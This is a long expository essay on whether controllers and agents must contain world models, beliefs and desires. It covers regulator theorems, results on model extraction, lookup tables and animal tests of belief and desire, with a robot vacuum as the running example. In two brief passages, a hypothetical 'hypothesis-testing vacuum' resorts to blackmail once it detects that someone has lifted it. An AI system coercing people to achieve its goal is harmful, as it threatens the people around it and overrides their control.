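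*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions of a more general version of the principle. The environment produces the disturbances by its own law, and the controller does not affect it. Wherever the whole system starts, it must eventually enter a set of target states and never leave. Once it is there, the controller must behave like a system that runs without input. Baltieri and colleagues find a further assumption of the standard version hard to motivate.

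Robot vacuums rarely satisfy these conditions. If someone watches the vacuum and decides how to obstruct it next based on what it does, the environment is not independent of the machine. A vacuum that sometimes gets permanently stuck under a sofa also doesn't satisfy the conditions, because it doesn't reach the target from every starting point.

Even where the principle applies, its models can be very simple. Baltieri and colleagues count one system as a model of another if we can assign each state of the second to a state of the first so that the assignment still holds as both systems change. The assignment may leave out any amount of detail, so a system with a single unchanging state is a trivial model of everything. The circuit with a capacitor and a resistor obeys the integrator's equations, so the capacitor models constant voltages just as well as the powered controller models constant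 disturbances.

Still, the integrator has something the brick lacks. If we disconnect the sensor so that the controller always receives an error of zero, the output stays at −5 and keeps cancelling the disturbance. A controller with an oscillating part would keep matching a wave it no longer sensed. This comes close to meeting the use definition, which requires a machine to run its model to predict what it isn't sensing, although the integrator's only "prediction" is that nothing will change.

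Baltieri and colleagues also prove that an observer can interpret any internal model of this kind as Bayesian reasoning about the disturbance. But the reasoning is degenerate, because the estimate changes over time and observations never affect it. A correctly set clock follows the time of day in the same way. The hypothesis-testing vacuum must also change its estimate when it finds evidence that somebody has hung it in the air.

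### How much control a bit of information can buy

Neither result covers a controller that does fairly well but not perfectly. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit that does. If Δ*H* is the amount by which a controller reduces the uncertainty about a system's state, then

Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*; *C*).

"Closed" means that the controller senses the system, and "open" is the largest reduction that any controller could achieve without sensing it. *I*(*X*; *C*) is the mutual information between the system *X* and the controller *C*, the same quantity used in the correlation definition of a model. Each bit of this information can therefore add at most one bit of control.

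In Touchette and Lloyd's example, a system is in state 0 or 1, and the controller can either leave it alone or switch it to the other state. If both states are equally likely and the controller can't sense which one the system is in, neither action makes the result more predictable. With one bit of information, the controller can identify the state and switch the system if it is in state 1, so the system always ends in state 0. With half a bit, it could remove at most half a bit of uncertainty. A controller may also waste information, so *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer treatment of the bound, calls a controller optimal only if every bit it gathers removes a full bit of uncertainty.

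This bound lets us infer something about the inside of a machine from its behaviour alone. If a controller reduces uncertainty by two bits more than the best controller without sensors could, it must share at least two bits of information with the system, and so it satisfies the correlation definition.

But the inference depends on what the controller can do without sensing. If the controller in the example could also set the system to 0 directly, it would need no information. Vacuum cleaners have a similar action. Suppose a crumb is equally likely to be on any of 16 squares. A vacuum that passes over every square with the suction on picks up the crumb wherever it is, and so removes four bits of uncertainty about its position without detecting anything. A clean floor in an ordinary room is therefore poor evidence of even a weak kind of model. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating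 Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, add that the bound covers only one step of control, whereas many goals take many steps.

### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Virgo and colleagues wanted a theorem that would apply to every good regulator, including the many simple artificial creatures that seem to manage without models. They describe an agent and its environment as two linked machines. At each step, the agent acts according to its internal state, the environment changes, and the agent's state then changes in response to its sensor input. An observer chooses which combinations of agent state and environment state count as success, and these form the "good set". The agent is a good regulator if the good set includes a "regulating set", a group of one or more combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

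For example, suppose a thermostat's only internal state is whether the furnace is on or off. The room warms by one degree per step with the furnace on and cools by one degree with it off. The thermostat turns the furnace off when the room reaches 66°F and on when it reaches 64°F, and the observer counts 64, 65 and 66 as good. If the furnace is on at 64, it stays on at 65, turns off at 66, stays off at 65, and turns on again at 64. These four combinations of furnace state and temperature form a regulating set.

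Virgo and colleagues then define a belief map, which gives for each internal state the environment states that occur with it in the regulating set. Here "on" occurs with 64 or 65, and "off" occurs with 65 or 66. We can interpret this to mean that when the furnace is on, the thermostat believes the room is at 64 or 65. One step later, the room should be at 65 or 66. If the sensor then registers 66, the furnace turns off and the belief becomes "65 or 66". This belief is true, although the thermostat had enough information to be certain of 66. Virgo and colleagues allow a belief to lose information in this way, but not to exclude a possibility that the evidence leaves open.

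Another map, the normative map, gives the environment states that are good for each internal state. Here, these are 64, 65 and 66 in both cases. An agent is a "subjective good regulator" if its beliefs change consistently, at least one internal state has a belief that some environment state could make true, and every environment state it believes possible is good. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator if and only if it is a subjective good regulator under these two maps.

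The proof is short because the belief map and the regulating set contain the same information. Sorting the four combinations by whether the furnace is on gives the belief map, and we can recover the four combinations from that map. The agent and environment always stay in the regulating set if and only if the beliefs change consistently.

Virgo and colleagues apply the theorem to a doorstop. It has only one internal state, so every door position in the regulating set goes with that state. The observer can say that the doorstop believes, correctly, that the door is in an acceptable position. But this belief never changes, whatever happens to the door, so Virgo and colleagues call the interpretation trivial and doubt that we should take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects. The detective's internal state changes with the evidence,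 so the beliefs the theorem assigns would change too.

On this account, the model depends on the observer as well as the machine. The observer has to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent's goal is, and which regulating set to use. If we counted every temperature from 60°F to 70°F as good, the same thermostat would have the same beliefs but a less demanding goal. Virgo and colleagues connect this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that attributing beliefs means taking a certain stance towards a system. The observer's choice is limited because the interpretation has to fit the machine's behaviour. We can narrow it further with Powers's test, an experiment to find which variable a machine holds steady.

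We can't use the theorem to infer a model from good control, because it lets us assign beliefs to a doorstop as readily as to a detective. But it does suggest that it would be useful to measure how much the assigned beliefs change with the evidence. By that measure, a thermostat ranks slightly above a doorstop, because it is assigned two beliefs instead of one.

### Extracting a model from choices between goals

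Richens and colleagues start with an agent that succeeds at many goals instead of one. They define a world model as a table that gives the probability of each possible next state for each state of the environment and each action. Someone could use this table to predict the effects of a long series of actions, so it is much richer than a function from floors to settings.

They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change, and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent observes the whole state, receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. One of their examples is a robot cleaner that has to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of subgoals that the agent must achieve in sequence,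 which is three for this robot. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

Richens and colleagues extract the probabilities by giving the agent goals with two alternatives and watching which one it pursues. Suppose a vacuum that drives at a thick rug gets onto it with probability 0.7. We ask it to try ten times and either succeed at most *r* times or succeed more than *r* times, and its first action commits it to one alternative. When *r* is 6, "more than six" has a 65% chance, so an optimal vacuum chooses it. When *r* is 7, "at most seven" has a 62% chance, so the vacuum switches. We can infer from the switch at seven out of ten that the probability is about 0.7, without looking inside the machine.

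If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

With *P* = 0.7 and a failure rate of 10%, the estimate is within 0.22 for goals of depth 11, within 0.07 for depth 101 and within 0.02 for depth 1,001. Even an agent that usually fails must have learned accurate probabilities if it meets the condition for deep enough goals.

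However, the bound allows large relative errors about rare events. For an event that happens once in a thousand attempts, the error at depth 101 could be almost 0.005, nearly five times the event's probability. An agent could therefore satisfy the conditions while knowing almost nothing about unusual events. This seriously limits the bound's use for judging vacuums, because the most revealing tricks rarely happen.

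Richens and colleagues also prove that agents optimizing only the immediate result of their next action need no such model. These agents must select the best action, but they don't need to represent how likely it is to work. An observer who saw all their choices could not narrow down the probabilities at all.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents with more training could handle deeper goals, and the average error of the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as in the formula. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's condition, but the method still produced accurate models as long as the agents did well on average. This makes the result more relevant to real machines, which are seldom good at everything, although the environment was tiny compared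 with a home.

### Weaker assumptions about the agent

Three papers from 2026 relax these conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows agents that act partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half, and agents that can't observe the whole state. For agents that do not act randomly, Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, and that the error then shrinks roughly like (log *n*)/*n*, faster than 1/√*n*.

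Surprisingly, the result for agents that can't see everything applies even to an agent that sees nothing. Cifuentes explains that such an agent can move at random until it has tried the rug ten times. Only its first choice, between "at most seven" and "more than seven", requires knowledge. The goals concern the true state of the world, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal while knowing nothing about its surroundings. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if slow success counted for less, as it does for a vacuum with a limited battery.

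Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, draws a conclusion about an agent's memory from good average performance alone. Suppose a vacuum is in a corridor where its sensors give the same readings whether or not it has just bumped into a closed bedroom door. If it has, its chance of getting into the bedroom is 10%, and otherwise it is 90%. The vacuum has to bet on whether it will get in. If the two cases are equally common and leave its memory in the same state, it must bet the same way in both and will win half its bets on average. A vacuum that remembered the bump could win 90%. So if a vacuum wins nearly 90% of these bets, it must remember something about the door.

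Nayebi also shows that bets at even odds don't always reveal the exact probabilities behind them, since the best bet is the same at 70% as at 90%. An observer can recover the probabilities by varying the odds. But no theorem of this kind can show that an agent makes distinctions its tasks never test. A vacuum's performance on ordinary floors gives no reason to think it distinguishes a suction unit from a can of paint.

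Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, reach a similar conclusion about robots on a tabletop. They prove that an agent that achieves a set of intended results, such as picking up a block that has nothing on top of it, must have a partial model, which covers the situations and actions that matter for those results and may leave out everything else. A partial model can still be genuine because, as Zhu notes, a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment.

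### A vacuum with one goal

Most of these theorems don't apply to a vacuum that has only a start button. It never receives alternative goals, so there are no choices from which to extract a table of probabilities. Accepting a few instructions would not help much. For goals of depth 3 and a failure rate of 10%, the theorem bounds the error for an event with a probability of one half at 0.53. That guarantees nothing, because a guess of one half can never be wrong by more than 0.5.

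Harwood and colleagues studied an agent with a single goal. The agent has *m* possible actions in each of *n* states, which gives *mⁿ* possible policies, or complete rules for choosing actions. If an observer begins with no idea which environment the agent is in, each policy is equally likely to be the best one. Learning which policy is optimal therefore gives the observer exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment. For 100 states and four actions, this is 200 bits. A complete table of transition probabilities for the same environment would contain 39,600 independent numbers, so the observer learns only a very small part of it from the policy.

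These 200 bits measure what an observer could work out from knowing that the policy is optimal. They need not correspond to anything like a map inside the machine. If turning left is optimal in every state, an observer also gets 200 bits from a machine that can only turn left. Harwood and colleagues therefore make no claim about what form a model inside the agent would take.

The hypothesis-testing vacuum pursues one goal under many different conditions, so a theorem that Richens and Tom Everitt published in 2024 fits this case better. Richens and colleagues summarize it as showing that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, a model of what causes what. They also argue that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Of these results, the 2024 theorem comes closest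 to the idea in the LessWrong thread. But it applies only to agents that perform well over a large set of changes, and the five tricks in the earlier trial fall far short of that.

Even if we could extract a model from the vacuum's choices, the vacuum might not use it. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not show that the agent uses the model for planning, or what the agent knows. A machine could simply store an answer for each version of the rug goal, with "more than *r*" when *r* is 6 or less and "at most *r*" when it is 7 or more. We can calculate from these answers that the chance of getting onto the rug is about 0.7, but the machine may contain no state that stands for that probability.

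Altering the machine can show whether it contains a model, as it did for the Sokoban network. If the vacuum stores a single value for its chance of getting onto the rug and uses it to make decisions, changing that value should affect every choice that depends on the rug, including the vacuum's routes through the room. In the machine with stored answers, changing one answer leaves the others as they were.

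Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of test may be circular. They think that assuming an agent will adapt sensibly when someone alters its model already assumes that it has a causal model. This is fair criticism of anyone who takes the adaptation for granted. But an experimenter can alter the value without knowing what will happen, and the vacuum's choices may not change in the right way.

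### The lookup table

The machine with stored answers is a smaller version of one that the philosopher Ned Block imagined. Block's machine holds conversations by looking up its replies in a list of every sensible conversation up to a certain length, which its programmers wrote in advance. It could talk as sensibly as a person, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own, because its programmers had done all the thinking.

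Someone could build a vacuum on the same plan, with a table that lists the best action for every possible history of sensor readings. It would do as well as the hypothesis-testing vacuum, however many tricks we played on it. If the table had a column for every goal, the vacuum would also satisfy the conditions of Richens and colleagues' theorem, and we could extract an accurate world model from it. Meeting those conditions therefore doesn't show whether a machine looks up its actions or works them out.

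The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, meaning an internal organization suited to pursuing goals. Garrabrant did not regard a lookup table as a direct counterexample, because perhaps only something with an agent-like architecture could have found the right entries. The architecture might then be in whatever produced the table instead of in the table. This may be true, but it doesn't help us judge the vacuum, because any beliefs behind the entries belong to whoever worked them out, just as the model used to design a thermostat belongs to its designer.

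A better reply is that nobody could build the table. If a vacuum's sensors can give ten different readings, the table would need an entry for each of the 10⁶⁰ possible histories of 60 readings, several billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. A real vacuum that could handle this many histories would have to produce its actions from something much smaller than the table.

A model can be far smaller than a list of the choices that can be calculated from it. The environment in Richens and colleagues' experiment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. Storing the choices for tests of 100 attempts alone, for every transition and every value of *r*, would take 202,000 entries, and other goals would add many more. An agent with limited memory that does well at all these goals is therefore likely to store the probabilities, or something equivalent, and calculate its choices when it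 needs them.

Still, small size doesn't guarantee a model. Kennaway's controller needs only one line of algebra, and the simple vacuum copes with countless arrangements of chairs using its bumper. A short rule is enough when one kind of response works for many situations. The argument from size is stronger when the situations require different responses, as paint in the suction unit and a floor that sheds dirt do. A small machine that handled many such situations, including ones its designers had never considered, could not be relying on a complete list, so it would have to exploit regularities in how the world works. None of these theorems proves that it must do so by running a model, but a model would be the first thing to look for inside it.

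## Testing whether beliefs and desires are separate in the machine

A vacuum can store a map of the furniture without having beliefs about where the furniture is. Suppose it records the position of every table leg it bumps into and uses those positions only to steer round the legs. The map could pass all the tests for a model, since an experimenter could decode it, alter it and watch the vacuum swerve to avoid a leg that isn't there. But a person who believes there is a table by the window can use that belief to walk round the table, put a lamp on it, or tell a guest where to sit. The same desire can also lead to different actions. Jay, who stayed away from the party to avoid Sally, might go there for the same reason if he thought she would be at the beach.

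To find out whether a machine has beliefs and desires of this kind, we have to check whether it can use the same internal state to pursue different goals, and whether it can use different information to pursue the same goal.

### Signals that describe and direct at once

The weight on a spring, from the 2009 thread, has no separation at all. If *x* is the weight's position, *x*₀ its resting point and *s* the stiffness of the spring, the spring's force is

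*F* = −*s*(*x* − *x*₀).

Anyone who measures the spring's force can calculate the weight's position, since *x* = *x*₀ − *F*/*s*. The same force pushes the weight back, so we can't make it misleading about the position without also changing how hard the spring pushes.

A thermostat has two parts, one for the temperature reading and one for the set value, where the spring has one. A candle near the sensor changes only the reading, and turning the dial changes only the set value. But the furnace responds only to the difference between them, so warming the sensor by three degrees has the same effect as turning the dial down by three degrees. Someone who watched only the furnace could not tell a thermostat with a reading of 60°F and a set value of 65°F from one with a reading of 63°F and a set value of 68°F.

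Many animal signals also combine information and response. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) named such signals after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories with a head at each end. When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks come running. The call does its job only if there is food, so it describes the situation. It also directs the chicks to come and eat. Millikan assumes that the call makes a chick run without the chick first forming a belief about food, consulting its desire to eat, and working out where to go.

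Millikan's honeybee example is closer to the vacuum with a map. A returning bee dances to show the others where it found nectar, and there is evidence that the dance makes them mark the place on an internal map. But if a bee only ever uses the mark to fly there, Millikan still counts it as a pushmi-pullyu representation. The vacuum's record of the table legs is like this if the vacuum uses it only for steering.

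Millikan argues that these representations are simpler than beliefs and desires, not combinations of the two. Purely descriptive states and pure goals are useless to an animal until it combines facts with goals, which takes at least a little practical reasoning. She expects that beliefs and desires evolved later, as specialized forms, and that people still have some of the older kind. For example, a woman's intention to catch the eight o'clock train gets her to the station, and she can also treat it as a fact when she plans the rest of her day.

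Artiga objects in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that theories like Millikan's imply that every representation is pushmi-pullyu, which removes much of the reason for having the category. This is a serious problem for a general theory of what representations are about. It matters less for judging a machine, because an engineer can check whether the machine ever uses a piece of information without the response that usually goes with it.

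The philosopher Kim Sterelny calls a state that passes this check a decoupled representation, meaning that it tracks some feature of the world but is not tied to any particular response. In his 2003 book *Thought in a Hostile World*, Sterelny treats decoupling as separate from reliable tracking. A cockroach that flees from a puff of air depends on one cue, and an animal that combines several cues is harder to fool. But an animal could combine a dozen cues and still do nothing except flee. Decoupling is worthwhile when the best response also depends on many other things. There are also intermediate stages. In *Pushmi-pullyu Representations and Mindreading in Chimpanzees*, Danón distinguishes "pure" pushmi-pullyu representations from more complex ones that allow an animal to respond more flexibly.

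The sensor-added vacuum uses the signal that its wheels meet no resistance only to stop them. The hypothesis-testing vacuum can use its conclusion that it is hanging in the air to choose among many actions, including blackmail.

A commenter in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* suggested that Roombas and sea slugs don't separate beliefs from desires because it isn't worth the extra complexity. That seems right for a machine with one job. But suppose a household robot has five errands and must act differently in each of 20 situations. With fixed responses it needs up to 100 rules, and a sixth errand requires 20 more. If it stores the situations separately from the errands and can work out what to do, it only has to add the errand. Wei Dai suggested that separate beliefs are also easier to share. If someone tells you that a bridge is closed, you can use the information even if the two of you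 are going to different places.

### The same choices from different beliefs

It is hard to discover this separation just by watching what an agent chooses. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, points out that an animal's behaviour shows what it wants only if we already know what it thinks, and the reverse. A commenter in the 2009 thread gave a numerical example. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and a ticket that may bring it a banana. If the apple has a utility of 1, the banana's utility is *u* and the agent thinks the banana will arrive with probability *p*, then

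*p* × *u* = 1.

The agent might think that the banana has a 50% chance of arriving and like bananas twice as much as apples. Or it might think that the chance is 20% and like bananas five times as much. Its choice between the apple and the ticket is the same either way.

The commenter suspected that switching from one pair to the other would cause inconsistencies elsewhere, and a further choice does distinguish the pairs. We can let the agent choose between getting an apple if the banana arrives and getting an apple if a die lands on one or two. The prize is the same either way, so it doesn't matter how much the agent likes bananas. The agent should bet on the banana if it thinks the banana has a 50% chance of arriving, but on the die, which wins one time in three, if it thinks the chance is 20%. Once we know the probability the agent assigns, we can work out the utility from the original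 choice.

However, this method assumes that an apple is worth the same to the agent whether or not the banana arrives. Without this assumption, no choice can distinguish the two. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability of each possible state of the world *s*, and *u*(*a*, *s*) the utility of taking action *a* in that state. Pick a positive weight *w*(*s*) for each state and define

*p*′(*s*) = *w*(*s*) *p*(*s*)  and  *u*′(*a*, *s*) = *u*(*a*, *s*) / *w*(*s*),

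with the weights chosen so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The weights cancel when we multiply, so every action has exactly the same expected utility as before.

In the banana example, weights of 0.4 and 1.6 turn probabilities of 50% and 50% into 20% and 80%. The banana's utility rises from 2 to 5. The apple's utility becomes 2.5 if the banana arrives and 0.625 if it doesn't. The bet on the banana is worth 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, as before, so the agent still prefers it to the die. New evidence doesn't help distinguish the two sets of probabilities either, because updating multiplies both by the same factors and the weights still cancel.

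We would usually reject the second description, because it would be odd to like apples four times as much when a banana is on its way. But the values of many things do depend on circumstances. An umbrella is worth more in the rain, so someone who carries one every day may think rain is likely, or may think it unlikely but hate getting wet.

Commenters in the thread disagreed about a dog that is poked with a hot poker whenever it barks, and soon barks less. One said that the dog now values barking less. Another said that its values had not changed, since it had always disliked pain and had merely learned that barking leads to it. SilasBarta thought it simpler to suppose that the connections that trigger barking had weakened, in which case there is no fact about whether a belief or a value changed.

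To distinguish between these accounts, someone could give the dog a drug that stops the poker from hurting, and let it discover this while it is not barking. This changes the value of the outcome without retraining the action that leads to it. If the dog had avoided barking because it expected pain, it should bark again as soon as it has a reason to. If only the connections had weakened, it should stay quiet until further training strengthens them.

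### Lowering the value of an outcome

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a pair of tests like this for animals in 1990. They defended the proposal against critics in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). They hold that we should explain an animal's action by belief and desire only if experiments show that the action results from a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action will produce that outcome. Evolution makes most behaviour look rational in an animal's normal surroundings, so the experimenter has to create a situation where the normal connections between actions and outcomes no longer hold. They warn that otherwise we will be tempted to say that even a sunflower turns towards the light because of what it wants.

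The test for desire lowers the value of an outcome. For a robot vacuum, it might go as follows:

1. Let the vacuum learn that pushing one pad gives it a minute of battery charge, and that pushing another opens the door to a dusty room.
2. Take the vacuum away from the pads and charge its battery fully, so that another minute of charge is worth nothing.
3. Disconnect both pads, put the vacuum back and count how often it pushes each one.

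If the vacuum pushes the charging pad less from the first trial, the pushing depended on the current value of charge. If it pushes as often as before, the earlier rewards had probably just strengthened a response. Disconnecting the pads prevents the vacuum from learning from the results, and how often it pushes the door pad shows whether it has become less active in general.

Experiments on rats have given mixed results. Hurley's *Making sense of animals* describes experiments in which rats got food by going to the place where it normally appears or by pressing a lever. In some, the experimenters lowered the value of the food by making the rats associate it with nausea. In others, they changed the setup so that the action no longer produced the food.

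| Action | Food made unpleasant | Action no longer produces food |
|---|---|---|
| Going to the food's usual place | Declines at once | Continues |
| Pressing the lever | Declines only after the rats have encountered the food again | Declines |

Strangely, the rats kept pressing the lever for food that they already avoided approaching. They seemed to know in one way, but not in another, that the food was bad. They pressed less once they had come across the food again without the lever. They still had to learn how much they now disliked the food, but they didn't need any new experience with the lever.

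The test should therefore let the robot relearn about the outcome, but not about the action. Heyes and Dickinson give a similar example with rats. A shift from hunger to thirst affects how hard rats work for sugar water only if they have previously had both the sugar water and the food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, a researcher who made hungry rats thirsty might see them work no harder for sugar water and wrongly conclude that their action had nothing to do with desire. Likewise, it would be fair to let the vacuum sit on its charger with a full battery for a while before the test.

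Overtraining can remove the effect. In a 1982 study, the psychologist Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for food pellets, then paired the pellets with illness. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less afterward, while rats that had earned 500 pressed about as often as before. The same movement can begin as a way of getting something and become a habit. A single test therefore can't show what kind of mind an animal has, and a tester should report how much practice a robot had.

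This test doesn't apply to the sensor-added vacuum, because no outcome's value affects whether its wheels stop. The hypothesis-testing vacuum, however, should no longer pursue blackmail once something else has put it back on the floor. Its goal of a clean floor is harder to test. We can lower the value of blackmail by making it unnecessary, but a clean floor may be the vacuum's one unchangeable goal, so we may have no way to lower its value.

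### Breaking the link between action and outcome

The test for belief keeps the value of the outcome the same and changes what produces it. The vacuum could get its minute of charge equally often whether or not it pushes the pad. In a harsher version, which psychologists call an omission schedule, it gets the charge only if it does not push. A vacuum that pushes because it believes that pushing brings charge should stop when it discovers that pushing no longer helps.

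Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put 40 hungry chicks in a situation like the harsher version. Each chick was in a straight alley with a familiar food cup. Light sensors followed the chick's shadow, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For half of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did, so they had to walk away from the food to reach it. If the cup was 50 cm away and the chick walked 10 cm towards it, the cup moved 20 cm and was then 60 cm away. If the chick walked 10 cm the other way, the cup followed and was then 40 cm away. For the control chicks, the cup moved only half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it, but they had to walk further than if it had stayed still.

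Hershberger gave each chick ten trials a day for ten days, with up to a minute per trial. When only the cup moved, the chicks that had to walk away from it succeeded in 35% of trials and the control chicks in 99%. When the whole visible environment moved with the cup, the figures were 22% and 94%. Most of the chicks that had to walk away kept chasing the cup along the alley. When the motor was off, the same chicks reached the food in at least 97% of trials, so they could walk well enough and wanted the food.

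Hershberger's purpose was to test Powers's theory that animals act by feedback control. We can see what the theory predicts by reversing the output in Kennaway's controller, so that *P* = *D* − *O*. If the disturbance is constant, the error *e* = *R* − *P* then obeys

d*e*/d*t* = *ke*.

The error grows instead of shrinking, at a rate proportional to its size. With *k* = 100, it doubles about every seven milliseconds. Each correction makes matters worse, as each of the chicks' steps did.

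A few chicks did better. One succeeded in 54 of its last 60 trials, even though its whole environment moved. It faced the side wall and shuffled sideways, with its head up, until a piece of glittering tape above the cup was straight in front of it. Then it lowered its head and ate. If it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup away like the others. Hershberger concluded that the chick had found a way to ignore the cup and had not relearned how to approach things.

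Heyes and Dickinson cited the chicks as evidence that approaching food does not depend on a belief that approaching will get it. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff replied that the chicks still got the food about 30% of the time, which might be enough to sustain such a belief. People also persist with methods that usually fail.

In response, Heyes and Dickinson described a pigeon that had learned to peck at a small visual signal that came before food. They then withheld the food whenever it pecked. The signal no longer predicted food, and the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. Once it stopped, the food came back, so the signal predicted food again and the pigeon resumed pecking. This happened twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had believed that pecking produced food, getting food without pecking should have weakened the belief, but instead it restored the pecking. This is a good answer to Allen and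 Bekoff for pigeons, but it doesn't show that the chicks failed for the same reason.

The rats show that an animal can fail this test with one action and pass it with another, so a failure is evidence about the action rather than the whole animal. Hershberger mentions earlier experiments in which reversed feedback produced runaway reflexes in people, who certainly have beliefs.

Passing is also limited evidence, because a machine that repeats whatever was recently rewarded will gradually stop pushing a useless pad, even if it has no belief about what the pad does. We can make the test harder by letting the vacuum discover the change without pushing the pad, for example by showing it that someone has cut the wire between the pad and the charger. If it then ignores the pad from the first trial, it has used what it learned about the pad to pursue a goal it already had.

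If someone rewired both vacuums so that the command to stop made their wheels spin, the sensor-added vacuum would keep sending that command. The hypothesis-testing vacuum should find out what its commands now do and send a different one.

### "Discovering Agents"

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) generalizes a similar idea by defining agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

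Their main example is a mouse standing on the middle of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and on the left with a probability of 10%. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

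so it should go right. If we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse should switch to the left. It should also switch if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time. If we make both changes, it should go right again. The mouse has to know about the changes, perhaps from many earlier trials. A mouse that failed to switch might only be uninformed, like the rats that had never tasted sugar water while thirsty.

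Kenton and colleagues also show how to distinguish what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. If we make the mouse equally likely to get the cheese wherever it ends up, it should stop responding to changes in the ice, which would show that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. We could use the same method to test whether a vacuum wants a low reading from its dirt sensor for its own sake or only because the reading helps it to clean the floor.

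Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone converts the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, and the room will keep getting colder. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, when an AI system learns by trial and error and then stops learning, they generally count the training process as an agent but not the trained system.

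This helps explain where a simple machine's apparent purpose comes from, but it doesn't give the machine beliefs, just as a thermostat doesn't contain its designer's model of the house. Some trained systems may be exceptions, since one with a memory might detect that its actions now have different effects and change what it does without further training. The vacuum with the added sensor counts as an agent only together with its engineers, while the hypothesis-testing vacuum counts as one by itself because it changes its own strategy.

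Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure's results depend on which variables the investigator includes. If we left the cheese out of our description of the mouse, we would conclude from the procedure that the mouse wanted to be on a certain square for its own sake. The procedure also relies on the assumption that agents always choose the best available policy, which few animals or robots do.

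More importantly, the procedure tests only half of the separation. Moving the cheese changes a fact about the world but not the mouse's appetite. A mouse that could never stop wanting cheese would pass as easily as one that stopped wanting it after a large meal. To find out whether the mouse's actions depend on a desire that can change, we would also have to test it after feeding it.

Two of the researchers, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, later proved the 2024 theorem about adaptation and causal models. If its conditions hold, a machine that passes many tests like the mouse's must have learned what its actions cause. But the theorem doesn't show that the machine could use this knowledge for a different goal.

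### How widely a belief or goal can be used

Even in animals that pass both of Heyes and Dickinson's tests, beliefs and desires may combine only in certain situations. Hurley imagines a monkey that has seen A dominate B and B dominate C, and concludes that A dominates C. It can use this conclusion for various purposes when dealing with other monkeys, but it may be unable to reason in the same way about which of three trees has the most fruit. Hurley calls such abilities "islands of practical rationality" and thinks that an animal can have its own reasons for acting in one kind of situation without being able to apply the same reasoning everywhere.

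Goals can be similarly limited. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* calls a desire "productive" if it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because, together with the belief that there is salad nearby, it leads to a desire to eat the salad. The paper contrasts this with AlphaZero, a chess program that is better than any human at reaching winning positions. If AlphaZero wanted to win chess matches, it might try to persuade people to play against it, but its goal concerns only the positions on a digital board. The paper also says that robot vacuums are not literally trying to clean a room, because their instructions are much more specific.

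The paper still attributes a very specific desire to a thermostat, namely to switch on the air conditioning when the thermometer reaches a certain temperature. This uses the word too loosely if we want desires to be separate from beliefs, because such a "desire" can use only one piece of information and lead to only one action.

DanArmak described an AI whose only goal is to gather information and which stores everything it knows in a network of beliefs. Every new belief is also a success, so each change in its beliefs changes how well it has achieved its goal. DanArmak concluded that the AI's beliefs and values were not very separate, although it could be highly intelligent.

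A perfect match between beliefs and successes doesn't make them the same state. If an AI has learned how deep a river is, someone could replace its goal with building a bridge, and it could use the depth to decide how long the supports should be. The same experiment would work on a robot vacuum that stores the positions of table legs. We could give it the new goal of delivering a cup of tea to the table by the window. If it first had to find all the furniture again by bumping into it, the stored positions were only part of its steering routine.

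## Choosing a standard for attributing beliefs and desires

Suppose two people have tested the vacuum that stores the positions of table legs and uses them only to steer round the legs, and they agree about all the results. If someone moves the table away from the window, the vacuum still swerves round the place where it used to be. One person says this is because the vacuum thinks the table is still there. The other objects that the vacuum doesn't think anything, and that its program just turns the wheels whenever it nears a stored position.

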